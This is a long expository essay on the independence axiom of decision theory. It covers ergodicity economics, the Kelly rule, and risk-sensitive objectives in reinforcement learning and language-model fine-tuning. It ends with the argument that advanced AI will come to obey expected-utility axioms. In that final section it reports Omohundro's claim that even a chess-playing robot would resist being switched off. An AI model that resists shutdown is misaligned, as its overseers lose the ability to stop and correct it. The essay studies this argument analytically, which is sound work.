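Even when a gamble's spread is limited, it can be too large for repetition to help in practice. A gamble that pays $2,000 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an average payoff of about $1,000 and a standard deviation of about $1 million. The agent would need about eleven million of these gambles to bring the ratio of the total's standard deviation to its average down to 0.3, the colleague's ratio after a hundred gambles.

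Some cautious agents never satisfy the first condition. A maximin agent, which looks only at the worst outcome, values the hundred bets at −$10,000, however unlikely that loss is. The exponential agent that refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth also fails the condition if the scale is dollars. Its deduction for risk grows in proportion to the number of bets, as the average total payoff does. The risk-weighted agent's deduction grows only with the square root of that number. This is why Samuelson can prove that one agent always refuses, while Armstrong can prove that another nearly always accepts.

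Armstrong's agent must also judge all its lotteries as a whole, which he presents as a consequence of giving up independence, and it must expect many of them. The sophisticated agent that gets the bets one by one doesn't do this. (A designer who sets one rule for thousands of decisions does face them as a package, a situation on which Johanna Thoma has based an argument of her own.)

Where the conditions hold, the agent acts almost as if it obeyed independence, but its preferences still violate the axiom. Armstrong's result thus limits the practical importance of the dispute without settling it. The rival rules lead to much the same choices when gambles are small and unconnected, but to different ones when gambles are large or linked to one another.

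### When gains multiply

Armstrong also assumes that the results of gambles add together. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that they multiply when an agent reinvests its money, so the average result can differ from the typical one. Suppose a fair coin decides each round whether an agent's whole wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%. The average result of a round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 times the starting wealth. But one win and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of it, so over many rounds wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

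After 100 rounds, an agent that began with $100 has about $13,150 on average, but the median result is 52 cents. Only about 14% of paths end above $100, since that takes at least 56 heads. More than half of the average comes from paths with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 games. Armstrong's ratio of standard deviation to average grows here instead of shrinking, and is over 4,000 after 100 rounds.

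The agent can do better by staking only a fraction f of its wealth each round. A win then multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a loss by 1 − 0.4f. After n rounds with h heads, its wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + 0.5f)ʰ(1 − 0.4f)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. As the share of heads approaches one half, the logarithm of growth per round approaches

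g(f) = ½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f).

At the best fraction, the slope of g is zero, so 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25. More generally, if each dollar staked gains b with probability p and loses a with probability q = 1 − p, the same steps give f = p/a − q/b, whenever that lies between 0 and 1. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Here it gives 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.25.

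| Share staked | Average factor per round | Typical factor per round | Average of $100 after 100 rounds | Median of $100 after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.006 | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth on every gamble will probably end up richer than one that stakes any other fixed share, and this probability approaches one as the number of gambles grows. Yet every increase in the stake raises the agent's average final wealth.

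### Ergodicity economics

Ole Peters and his colleagues have built a theory of choice on this gap, which they call ergodicity economics. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel copies equals its average over time along a single path. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose judging gambles by the growth of wealth over time. Their method doesn't need a utility function, but its user has to specify the dynamics, meaning how the result of one round affects the next.

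Peters and Adamou (2018) state the method in general form in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. The agent finds a function v of wealth whose changes from round to round are ergodic, then chooses the option under which v grows fastest. This function is wealth itself if gains add and the logarithm of wealth if they multiply.

They accept that an average over copies is relevant where people pool and share their results. Even a little pooling makes a large difference in the coin game. If three agents toss separate coins, stake everything and divide the total equally after each round, their wealth typically grows by a factor of about 1.016 a round, more than a lone agent can achieve with the Kelly rule. Samuelson made the same point about insurance. A company makes each owner safer by dividing the same ships among more owners, whereas insuring more ships only adds risks. Copies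 of an AI agent that share one budget are like the owners, provided that their gambles are independent.

*On The Independence Axiom* presents the growth-maximising agent as violating independence but still safe from exploitation. Because v depends on the dynamics, the agent may rank two gambles differently depending on what surrounds them, which the axiom forbids. Resolute choice is supposed to keep the agent safe.

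### Whether a growth maximiser breaks the axiom

A commenter on the essay objects that the agent in the coin game has an ordinary utility function. The logarithm of its final wealth is the logarithm of its starting wealth plus the logarithms of all the growth factors, so an agent that maximises growth also maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, such an agent satisfies independence over lotteries whose outcomes are amounts of final wealth, so it can't make the usual pair of Allais choices. A dealer can't exploit it, or any other expected utility maximiser. It also needs no resolve to keep to its plan, because it would choose the same stake if it started afresh in any round.

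The agent bets differently depending on what other bets are available, but so do agents that obey independence. Another commenter imagines someone whose utility is linear except for a jump at $1,000. An even chance of winning $999 or losing $1,000 is a bad bet for this person today. Being able to bet $10 on a fair coin tomorrow may make it a good one, because if they win $999 today, a win tomorrow would take them past $1,000. Their preferences over final results haven't changed. Independence applies to those preferences, so it allows an agent to take tomorrow's bet into account when judging today's.

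The essay's reply is that the two agents choose differently when gains add rather than multiply. Growth over time then requires a linear v, which makes the agent indifferent to risk, while an agent with logarithmic utility stays cautious. Suppose an agent with $1,000 can repeatedly toss a fair coin that either adds $600 or subtracts $500. The linear agent accepts because it gains $50 a round on average. The logarithmic agent refuses the first toss if it considers that toss alone, because 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1.

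This difference is real but narrow. The linear agent has a one-in-four chance of losing the first two tosses and having nothing left. If it can borrow without limit, it will gain about $50 a round in the long run. If it has to stop at zero, the gains no longer simply add, and ignoring the risk is a poor way to grow its wealth. As the commenter points out, the two agents act almost alike when the bets are small compared with their wealth.

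The author also proposes a direct violation of independence. Two lotteries share a component C, and the agent prefers one when C is a process that multiplies wealth and the other when C adds to it. But a single draw decides whether C happens, and a single draw never averages out. For example, suppose the choice is between growth of 1% a round for certain and one coin toss that fixes growth at either 0% or 3% forever. Neither option is almost certain to overtake the other. Peters and Adamou's criterion requires a growth rate that is the same along every path, and the coin toss doesn't have one, so the criterion can't rank the two options. Another commenter argues that the theory violates completeness, because no single function makes both additive and multiplicative gambles ergodic.

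A single draw of this kind settles each mixture that the independence axiom is about. To rank these mixtures, a growth maximiser needs a further rule. If it takes the probability-weighted average of the growth rates, it satisfies independence over them. If it gives extra weight to the lower rate, it violates the axiom and needs the same defence as any other resolute agent. The study of growth doesn't favour either rule, but it does support the claim that an agent that reinvests its winnings and cares about how it will typically fare should not use a utility function that is linear in money.

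### Whether everyone should maximise growth

Peters and Adamou go further and claim that an agent should choose the process whose probability of being ahead approaches one as time passes. In 1963 Samuelson considered a simpler rule, which was to pick whichever option is more likely to leave the agent better off. He rejected it because it can lead to cyclic preferences, and because it would recommend a gamble with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. Peters and Adamou avoid both problems by letting time run until the probability approaches one.

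But real agents stop after finitely many rounds, and the unlikely outcomes may then involve enormous sums. Ross objects that a result about probabilities in the limit is too weak to show that every utility function except the logarithm is irrational. He adds that a long horizon doesn't single out the logarithm either. In the coin game, an agent whose utility is −1/w stakes about an eighth of its wealth each round, however many rounds are left. It will almost certainly fall behind the Kelly bettor in the end, but it cares more about the cases where luck is bad, and it does better in those.

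Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, uses a standard investment problem to show how special the logarithmic case is. An investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one whose price moves at random in proportion to its level. The share in the risky asset that maximises growth is its extra expected return over the safe asset, divided by the square of its volatility. Under a common family of utility functions, the best share is that figure divided by γ, a measure of risk aversion, and the logarithm is the case γ = 1. With an extra expected return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser puts everything into the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 4 puts in a quarter.

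Toda concedes that this comparison won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory from the start. His own criticism is that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. As an example, he asks how it would handle a person who earns, spends and saves over three periods of life, a routine problem for economists. Peters and Adamou say that their theory is testable, because people's apparent utility functions should change when the dynamics change, and cite experiments in which this happened. These experiments are evidence about how people behave, but they can't show that a person with γ = 4 is making a mistake, which is the claim at issue when the theory is used as a standard of rationality.

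### Growth objectives in learning agents

The gap between average and typical results is a practical problem in reinforcement learning, which usually aims at the average. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use the same coin game but let the agent choose what share of its money to stake. Staking everything maximises the expected return, but in their simulation ten agents that did this all ended up with almost nothing. In another of their experiments, agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm, staked more sensibly but still lost money over time. Switching the goal to average reward per step doesn't help, because the algorithm would still take an expected value first.

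At least one of their examples doesn't need a new objective. A delivery robot can take a quick route, which yields about 89 points a trip but carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, or a safe route that yields 80. The quick route is better for one trip, but repeating it will almost certainly destroy the robot eventually, and a destroyed robot earns nothing more. On these numbers, the safe route has the higher expected total once the robot has 23 or more trips to make, so an ordinary agent that counts the rewards of all its trips would choose it. The coin game is different because a longer horizon only makes staking everything look better on average.

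Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. The first learns a transformation of the return from data, similar to v, and trains the agent on changes in the transformed return. With this remedy, the same algorithm learned a winning policy. Such an agent still maximises the expected value of a function of its return, so it doesn't break independence over returns. The method needs a whole sequence of returns to learn the transformation. The second remedy makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the compounding.

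Sheng and Baumann (2025) propose the third remedy in *Beyond expected value*. They add an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective, weighted by a parameter λ. They tested this on two standard simulations, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. The landing agent did better than the ordinary version at every non-zero λ they tried, and the pole-balancing agent did better at most of them.

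These results are weaker evidence for growth objectives than they look. Sheng and Baumann estimate growth by adding up the rewards over N steps and taking the Nth root, with N set to 2 for the lander and 5 for the pole. This compresses large rewards but doesn't measure compound growth, and they describe the rewards in the pole task as relatively ergodic. The mean score also rose along with the median, whereas an agent that gave up some average reward for a better typical result would show a lower mean. The new term may therefore just have helped the algorithm to learn. Baumann and colleagues say that all three methods have been tried only in fairly simple environments, and that nobody yet has a principled measure of how non-ergodic the usual test tasks are.

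## What reinforcement learning agents maximise

Most reinforcement learning agents are trained to maximise expected return, and the standard methods for finding the best policy rely on the independence axiom. A designer who wants a more cautious agent can replace the expected return with a measure of risk, but the agent's plan then often conflicts with its later choices, as in the Allais tree.

### Expected return as expected utility

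At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of all the rewards. Many designers discount the rewards, multiplying each one by a number γ slightly below 1 for every step before the agent receives it.

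A history is the complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. A policy gives every possible history a probability, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over histories. If the utility of a history is its return, the policy's expected return is its expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected return satisfies all four axioms. Such an agent can still be cautious about money, because utility is assigned to histories rather than money.

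Comparing every policy is hopeless, since two possible actions in each of 50 states already give about a quadrillion policies. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids this by working backward from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Without discounting,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) × max Q(s′, a′).

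Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for the current step, p(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose the agent gets 5 half the time. Otherwise it chooses between 4 for sure and an even chance of 3.5 or 10. The gamble averages 6.75, so it is the better action on that branch, and the whole problem is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6.75 = 5.875. The agent can choose the gamble without using the other branch's payoff.

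Putting the maximum inside the sum relies on independence. The planner picks the best continuation in each state separately, then combines the states. This is correct only if replacing one continuation with a better one never makes the whole worse, whatever happens in the other states. In the axiom's terms, the two continuations are A and B, the chance of reaching the state is p, and what happens in the other states is C. Planning this way also requires that rewards already received make no difference to the best action from here on.

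### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. To find out when this is true, Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. The four axioms alone yield a utility for each history, and the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened, whereas the usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step.

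For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires the strength of the agent's preference between them to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. If γ(t) = 1, an agent with an even chance of A or B does not care which of them gets the extra step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a history's utility has the form

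u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The discount factor is therefore part of the preferences, and it may vary from step to step. A goal such as "take different actions in the two rooms, in either order" violates the fifth axiom, because the right action in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first.

Some goals with several objectives violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise earnings while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 3 with a score of −1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns 0 with a score of +1. An even mixture of B and C meets the safety limit and earns 1.5, while an even mixture of A and C earns only 0.5. The company prefers the mixture with B because C's spare safety makes up for B's shortfall. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure and show that such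 goals can also violate continuity.

Their example of a risk-averse goal penalises variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

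Memory corrects the policy, but the goal still violates independence. Suppose the goal scores each lottery by its average payoff minus three times the variance. A sure 2 then scores higher than a sure 1, so independence requires an even chance of 2 or 1 to score higher than a sure 1 too, but it scores only 0.75. A designer could write a reward for the enlarged state that produces the desired policy here, but no reward has an expected sum that ranks all lotteries as this goal does.

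*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and claims, citing the Allais choices, that the axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That claim is too broad, since the axiom allows any attitude to risk that a single utility curve can represent. The paper also calls the axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition.

Expected utility also has a practical advantage for designers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that it lets them specify the reward separately from how the environment works, which helps when the environment is complex or unknown.

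### A reversal at the 50% level

Much of the work on cautious agents uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α, CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst outcome. In the example with the sure 4, α is 50%, so the agent considers only the worst half of outcomes.

| Time and option | Possible returns | Average of the worst half |
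|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, plan to take 4 | 5 (50%), 4 (50%) | 4 |
| Beforehand, plan to gamble | 3.5 (25%), 5 (50%), 10 (25%) | 4.25 |
| At the choice, take 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 |
| At the choice, gamble | 3.5 (50%), 10 (50%) | 3.5 |

Beforehand, the gamble's worst half is split evenly between 3.5 and 5. At the point of choice, 5 is no longer possible, so the worst half is all 3.5. The agent therefore plans to gamble but then prefers the sure 4.

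CVaR is a form of risk-weighted utility in which utility is linear in the return. At the 50% level, r(p) is zero for probabilities up to a half and 2p − 1 above that. The agent prefers 4 to the gamble, but when each is mixed with 5, it prefers the mixture containing the gamble. Even the weakest version of independence forbids this outright reversal.

The Bellman step fails here too. A planner that picks the action with the best CVaR on the branch chooses 4, so it never finds the plan worth 4.25. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), critics regard such inconsistency over time as typical of irrational behaviour, and it also prevents the planner from dividing the problem into stages.

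*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over time. An agent with "fixed" CVaR applies the same level afresh in each state, so it is a naive chooser. Engineers can avoid the reversal by committing the agent to its initial policy, nesting CVaR step by step, or replacing CVaR with exponential utility.

### Fixing the policy at the start

A committed agent takes the gamble because it scored best at the start, so this is resolute choice. The engineering is easier than it sounds, thanks to another way of writing CVaR:

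CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (average shortfall below η)/α].

The threshold η can be any number. In the example, the best threshold for the gambling plan is 5. That plan has a 25% chance of falling short of 5 by 1.5, so its average shortfall is 0.375 and its score is 5 − 0.375/0.5 = 4.25.

Suppose the agent reaches the branch and keeps the threshold of 5. The sure 4 falls short by 1, while the gamble falls short by 0.75 on average, so the agent still prefers the gamble and has no reason to change its plan. With the threshold fixed, it maximises expected utility, with a utility curve that bends at 5. It still violates independence, because the best threshold depends on the whole decision tree. If the choice between 4 and the gamble were the entire problem, the best threshold would be 4, and the agent would take the sure amount.

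When rewards arrive over several steps, the agent has to track how much it has already collected to calculate how far it is from the threshold. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add this running total, which they call "stock", to the state. Their planner also tracks the whole distribution of future returns, which lets it optimise CVaR and various other goals that ordinary planning can't. They built a deep learning agent on these principles and tested it in small grid worlds and on the video game Pong. By changing the initial stock, they could make a single trained Pong agent aim for different final scores.

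The extra memory makes planning take more computation, and storing the wrong quantity can give wrong answers. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that storing a risk level instead of the running total works for evaluating a fixed policy but fails for finding the best CVaR policy.

In the example, we can evaluate a fixed policy by imagining an adversary who decides how much of the worst half comes from each branch. If a share y comes from the branch with the choice, the score is 5(1 − y) plus y times the CVaR of the agent's action there at level y. The adversary picks the y that minimises this, which gives the correct score for either plan. But a planner that optimises at each risk level picks the agent's action after the adversary has picked y, so it can use the sure 4 against some values of y and the gamble against others. It calculates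 a score of about 4.46, although no plan scores more than 4.25.

A policy that an agent commits to at the start need not look inconsistent later. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs later risk measures under which keeping to the policy is consistent. This resembles Machina's account of the Allais agent, whose later preferences also depend on its original plan. The construction shows that such measures exist, but not that an agent has a reason to adopt them.

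### Nesting the measure

A nested agent also works backward, but replaces the average in the Bellman equation with CVaR at each step. On the branch, it scores the sure 4 above the gamble, which it scores at 3.5. At the start, it faces an even chance of 5 or 4, which it scores at 4. It plans to take the sure 4 on the branch, and does so. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that an optimal policy of this type need not depend on the history.

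Like a sophisticated chooser, the agent plans only what it will later want to do, so it misses the 4.25. But a sophisticated chooser that scores whole lotteries by CVaR would give up as much as 0.25 beforehand to bind itself to the gamble. The nested agent would not, because it scores the gambling plan at only 3.5. Its measure can score a two-stage lottery differently from the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

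Because of this, the agent's score depends on when it learns the results. Samuelson's example has a hundred bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. An agent that averages only the worst half of outcomes values the bets at about $3,800 if it learns only the total. If it hears each result in turn, the nested measure counts every toss as a loss and values them at −$10,000. If the agent had to take all the bets, it would therefore pay up to about $13,800 to hear only the total, even though hearing each result would not change its winnings.

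This caution is easier to defend if the agent doubts its probabilities. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) links nested measures closely to robust planning, in which the agent prepares for unfavourable probabilities at each step. But if the probabilities are known and the tosses are independent, the agent is preparing for a run of bad luck that will almost never happen.

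Other penalties for risk can fail in a different way. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a penalty on volatility in a grid where the short route to the goal passes through a dangerous corridor. At intermediate levels of risk aversion, the agent still goes through the corridor and only waits for a couple of moves near the end, so that the reward comes slightly later.

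### Exponential utility and the limits of step-by-step planning

Exponential utility needs neither extra memory nor nesting. The agent maximises

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)],

where E means the average and a negative λ makes the agent cautious. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this goal for Markov decision processes in 1972. A 2024 review, *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the most frequently used measure in risk-sensitive control. Since it is an expected utility, it satisfies independence. In the example, an agent with λ between 0 and about −1.39 takes the gamble, and a more cautious one takes the 4, whether it decides beforehand or on the branch.

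Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study planners that choose the best action state by state in problems with finitely many steps and no discounting. They prove that the average and exponential utility are the only continuous measures of total return that such a planner can optimise exactly in every one of these problems, apart from measures that give the same ranking as one of these. This holds even if the planner tracks the full distribution of future returns.

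The proof uses the two assumptions in the Bellman equation. If one distribution of returns scores higher than another, it must still do so after the planner mixes each with the same third distribution. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, this independence condition and continuity reduce the measure to an expected utility. Adding a constant c to every return also must not change the ranking. Since a utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, this requires

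u(x + c) = k × u(x) + m

for every x, where k and m may depend on c. Among continuous increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials satisfy it.

The result does not rule out the method with a running total, since adding the total changes what counts as a state. It gives designers a reason to care about independence even where there are no dealers or sure losses, because exact planning with little computation requires it. But this requirement comes from a method of computation, so it can't show that a preference for protecting the worst half is irrational. Planning without extra memory also excludes many utility functions that satisfy independence, such as the square root of the return.

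Exponential utility also has drawbacks. The agent stays equally cautious however much it has earned, like the one that refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. Marthe and colleagues point out that the simple recursion no longer works with discounting. The planner then has to adjust the utility function at each step, and the best action may depend on the time as well as the state.

### Risk-sensitive training of language models

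Designers now train language models on some of these objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score responses, and designers then train the language model to raise its average score. A model with a high average can still, on rare occasions, give very harmful responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore train on CVaR in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, and make the level α an input that the user can set.

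They trained one model at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table gives harmfulness test scores for the worst 20% of responses, where higher is safer.

| Model | Score on the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | −2.83 |
| Same model with the risk level in its prompt | 0.98 |
| Trained only at the 90% level | 5.57 |
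| Trained only at the 20% level | 8.58 |
| One model with an adjustable level | 8.54 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the one trained specifically for that level and has about 1% more parameters than the original. These scores come from an automated model of harm, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The two models were also close when a separate language model judged them, with the specialised version winning 56% of the time.

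Their method calculates CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so good results on one prompt can't make up for a bad tail on another. For each prompt, training scores the completed response, so the model learns a whole policy for writing it and does not reassess the risk after each word.

In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use exponential utility with a positive λ, which favours high rewards, to try to stop models from settling too early on familiar ways of solving mathematics problems. In a toy test with 100 actions, they started the agent near an action worth 0.6, when the best was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with λ of 4 or more found the best action.

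They then trained five language models. Their version raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct by an average of about four percentage points over the standard algorithm, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or improved. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) adapts the idea to language models that fill in a text gradually, making the risk adjustment depend on how much of the text is complete.

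The new objective changes how much weight each problem gets. With λ = 2, a small improvement on a problem the model almost never solves counts about 7.4 times as much as the same improvement on one it almost always solves. This does not make the model risk-seeking. Rewards in these tasks are typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so on any single problem both objectives favour the highest chance of being correct.

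Caution can hinder exploration. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that methods which learn from the worst returns often ignore strategies with high returns, and can get stuck. The paper's proposed method starts with milder risk aversion so that the agent can learn from its successes first.

### Why the objective does not settle the preferences

A training objective is a rule for changing a policy. It describes the trained agent's preferences only if training finds the best policy and the agent applies the same standard to new choices, and either condition can fail.

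Training may stop at an inferior policy, as in Jiang and colleagues' toy test. Even a risk-neutral objective can produce an agent with a slight bias about risk. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents with different risk settings to choose between a certain option and a risky one, and the agent with the neutral setting was slightly risk-averse.

Even if training succeeds perfectly, it shows only how the agent chooses in situations like those it trained on. Suppose that in every training task the safe option also had the higher average reward. An agent that always takes the safe option would then earn the same as one that picks the option with the higher average, so their rewards could not be used to distinguish them. They would choose differently if a gamble had the higher average. Independence concerns choices across many different menus, so success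 on a narrow set of tasks is little evidence of whether an agent satisfies it.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found such gaps when they tried to instil a specific exponential utility function for money. They gave a model a written description of a risk-averse character, then trained a copy to respond in the same way without the description, rather than using reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained models on worked answers to gambles, using the same target. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list of options, these comparison models often put everything into the gamble. The largest character-trained model, by contrast, was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. Character training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards, which was not part of the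 target.

During training, a language model that answers a question about a million-dollar gamble receives a score for its answer, not the million. If the people or programs that grade it give higher scores to the common Allais choices, the policy with the highest expected reward makes those choices. A model with that policy satisfies independence over its own rewards but violates it over the money in the question. Liu and colleagues' training is similarly limited. It makes harmful responses rarer but doesn't specifically train the model to turn down a risky investment on a user's behalf.

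## Whether competition and training will make AI systems obey the axioms

Some writers on AI safety predict that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms whatever objective their developers train them on. They argue that an agent that violates the axioms loses things it wants, and that training, competition and the agent's own attempts to improve itself will remove whatever causes such losses. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that rationality requires the axioms.

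### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 AI conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He counts an agent as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and gain nothing. Other people can profit from such preferences, so they have a reason to look for them. Omohundro therefore thinks that economic competition and natural selection push agents towards rational behaviour.

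But competitive pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. Omohundro argues that a system that can rewrite its own code would look for every weakness that anyone might exploit and fix them all, unless a repair took too many resources. It would end up maximising expected utility. In the abstract of the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) predicts slightly more cautiously that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He concludes that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while it was off.

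Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, doesn't require a system that rewrites itself. Even without knowledge of the axioms, an agent that keeps paying for taxi rides in a circle may notice the waste, or its programmers may, or a learning algorithm may reinforce staying put.

Yudkowsky does not expect agents to be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. For example, if a lemma makes a theorem easier to prove, an agent may give the theorem a low probability when asked about it alone, and then give a higher probability to the theorem and the lemma together. This is inconsistent, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is to be true. He predicts that people won't be able to name a large inconsistency in advance, because any inconsistency simple enough for us to foresee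 would take the agent little computation to remove.

One can set the argument out in three premises.

1. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not accept such trades.
3. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts like an expected utility maximiser helps us to predict what it will do.

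Exploitability and avoidance, together with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, imply that advanced systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. The systems need not contain or use a utility function. Informativeness, if true, would make this conclusion useful. Each premise is open to serious objections.

### Continuity has no money pump

Thornley disputes that agents that violate completeness are exploitable, and the money pumps for independence work only against agents that choose in certain ways. The clearest gap is continuity, because nobody has produced a sure-loss argument for it, while Gustafsson gives one for each of the other three axioms.

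Suppose an agent looks after customer records. It prefers a $100 fee with no leak to a $50 fee with no leak, and it prefers either to a leak. The agent violates continuity if it prefers the certain $50 to every gamble between $100 and a leak, however unlikely the leak. It also prefers $90 without a leak to $50 without one, so by transitivity it prefers $90 to all those gambles too. It will therefore pay $10 to remove any risk of a leak, whether that risk is 10% or one in a trillion.

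This is strange, but it isn't a sure loss. The agent would nearly always have been $10 better off if it had refused to pay, but in the remaining case the payment prevents a leak, which is what it most wants to avoid. Over a thousand jobs it would spend $10,000 to lower the chance of a leak by about one in a billion. A rival that ignored the risk would almost certainly earn more, so competition might well drive the agent out of business. The cause would be the agent's extreme caution, not a cycle of trades that left it where it started with less money.

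The agent is also not an easy target for blackmail. If a stranger demands $10 in return for not causing a leak, the agent has to consider that he may be lying, and that spending the $10 on better security may lower the risk more than paying him would.

An agent can violate continuity and still satisfy the other three axioms. For instance, it might compare options by the chance of a leak and consider its expected fee only to break ties. But almost everything the agent does will slightly change the chance of a leak, so it would hardly ever consider the fee. A forecaster who finds such an agent implausible may assume continuity as a simplification. That assumption is about how people will build the system, and the threat of exploitation does not support it.

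### What an unexploited weakness costs

The claim that AI systems will avoid exploitable preferences has some initial plausibility. Developers work hard to make systems capable, customers abandon those that perform badly, and AI increasingly helps to improve other AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, these pressures should make such preferences less common.

But an agent loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits. To run a money pump, a dealer has to know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them and have the right things to trade. For example, a dealer who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit an agent's circular preferences about it.

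Company boards are a useful comparison. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of three directors can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even though no director has circular preferences. Boards that vote by majority nevertheless survive in very competitive markets, either because such cycles seldom hurt them or because majority voting has advantages that make up for the harm. The comparison with AI systems is imperfect, since a chair who chooses the order of the votes can exploit the cycle. If the board votes on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, the result is Z, and other orders produce X or Y. But this gives the chair influence without causing the company a sure loss, and the board can stop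 the cycle by declining to reopen a settled question.

Most exploitation in real life doesn't rely on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from badly informed ones, and powerful states make threats. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from any of this. The dealer who had already seen the coin land could take money from a perfect expected utility maximiser. An adversary whose money pumps fail can use one of these methods instead, and a developer may protect an agent better by teaching it to recognise a false invoice than by making its preferences more consistent.

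If an AI agent ran a shop at a loss in a trial, that would not by itself be evidence about the axioms, because mistaken beliefs could cause the loss even if its preferences were sound. Suppose the agent sells a drink for $2 that cost it $3. It may have misread the supplier's price, or believed a customer who claimed to be entitled to a discount. To test its preferences, one would have to give it accurate information about every price and offer, and then see whether it still traded its way to a position worse than one it could have kept.

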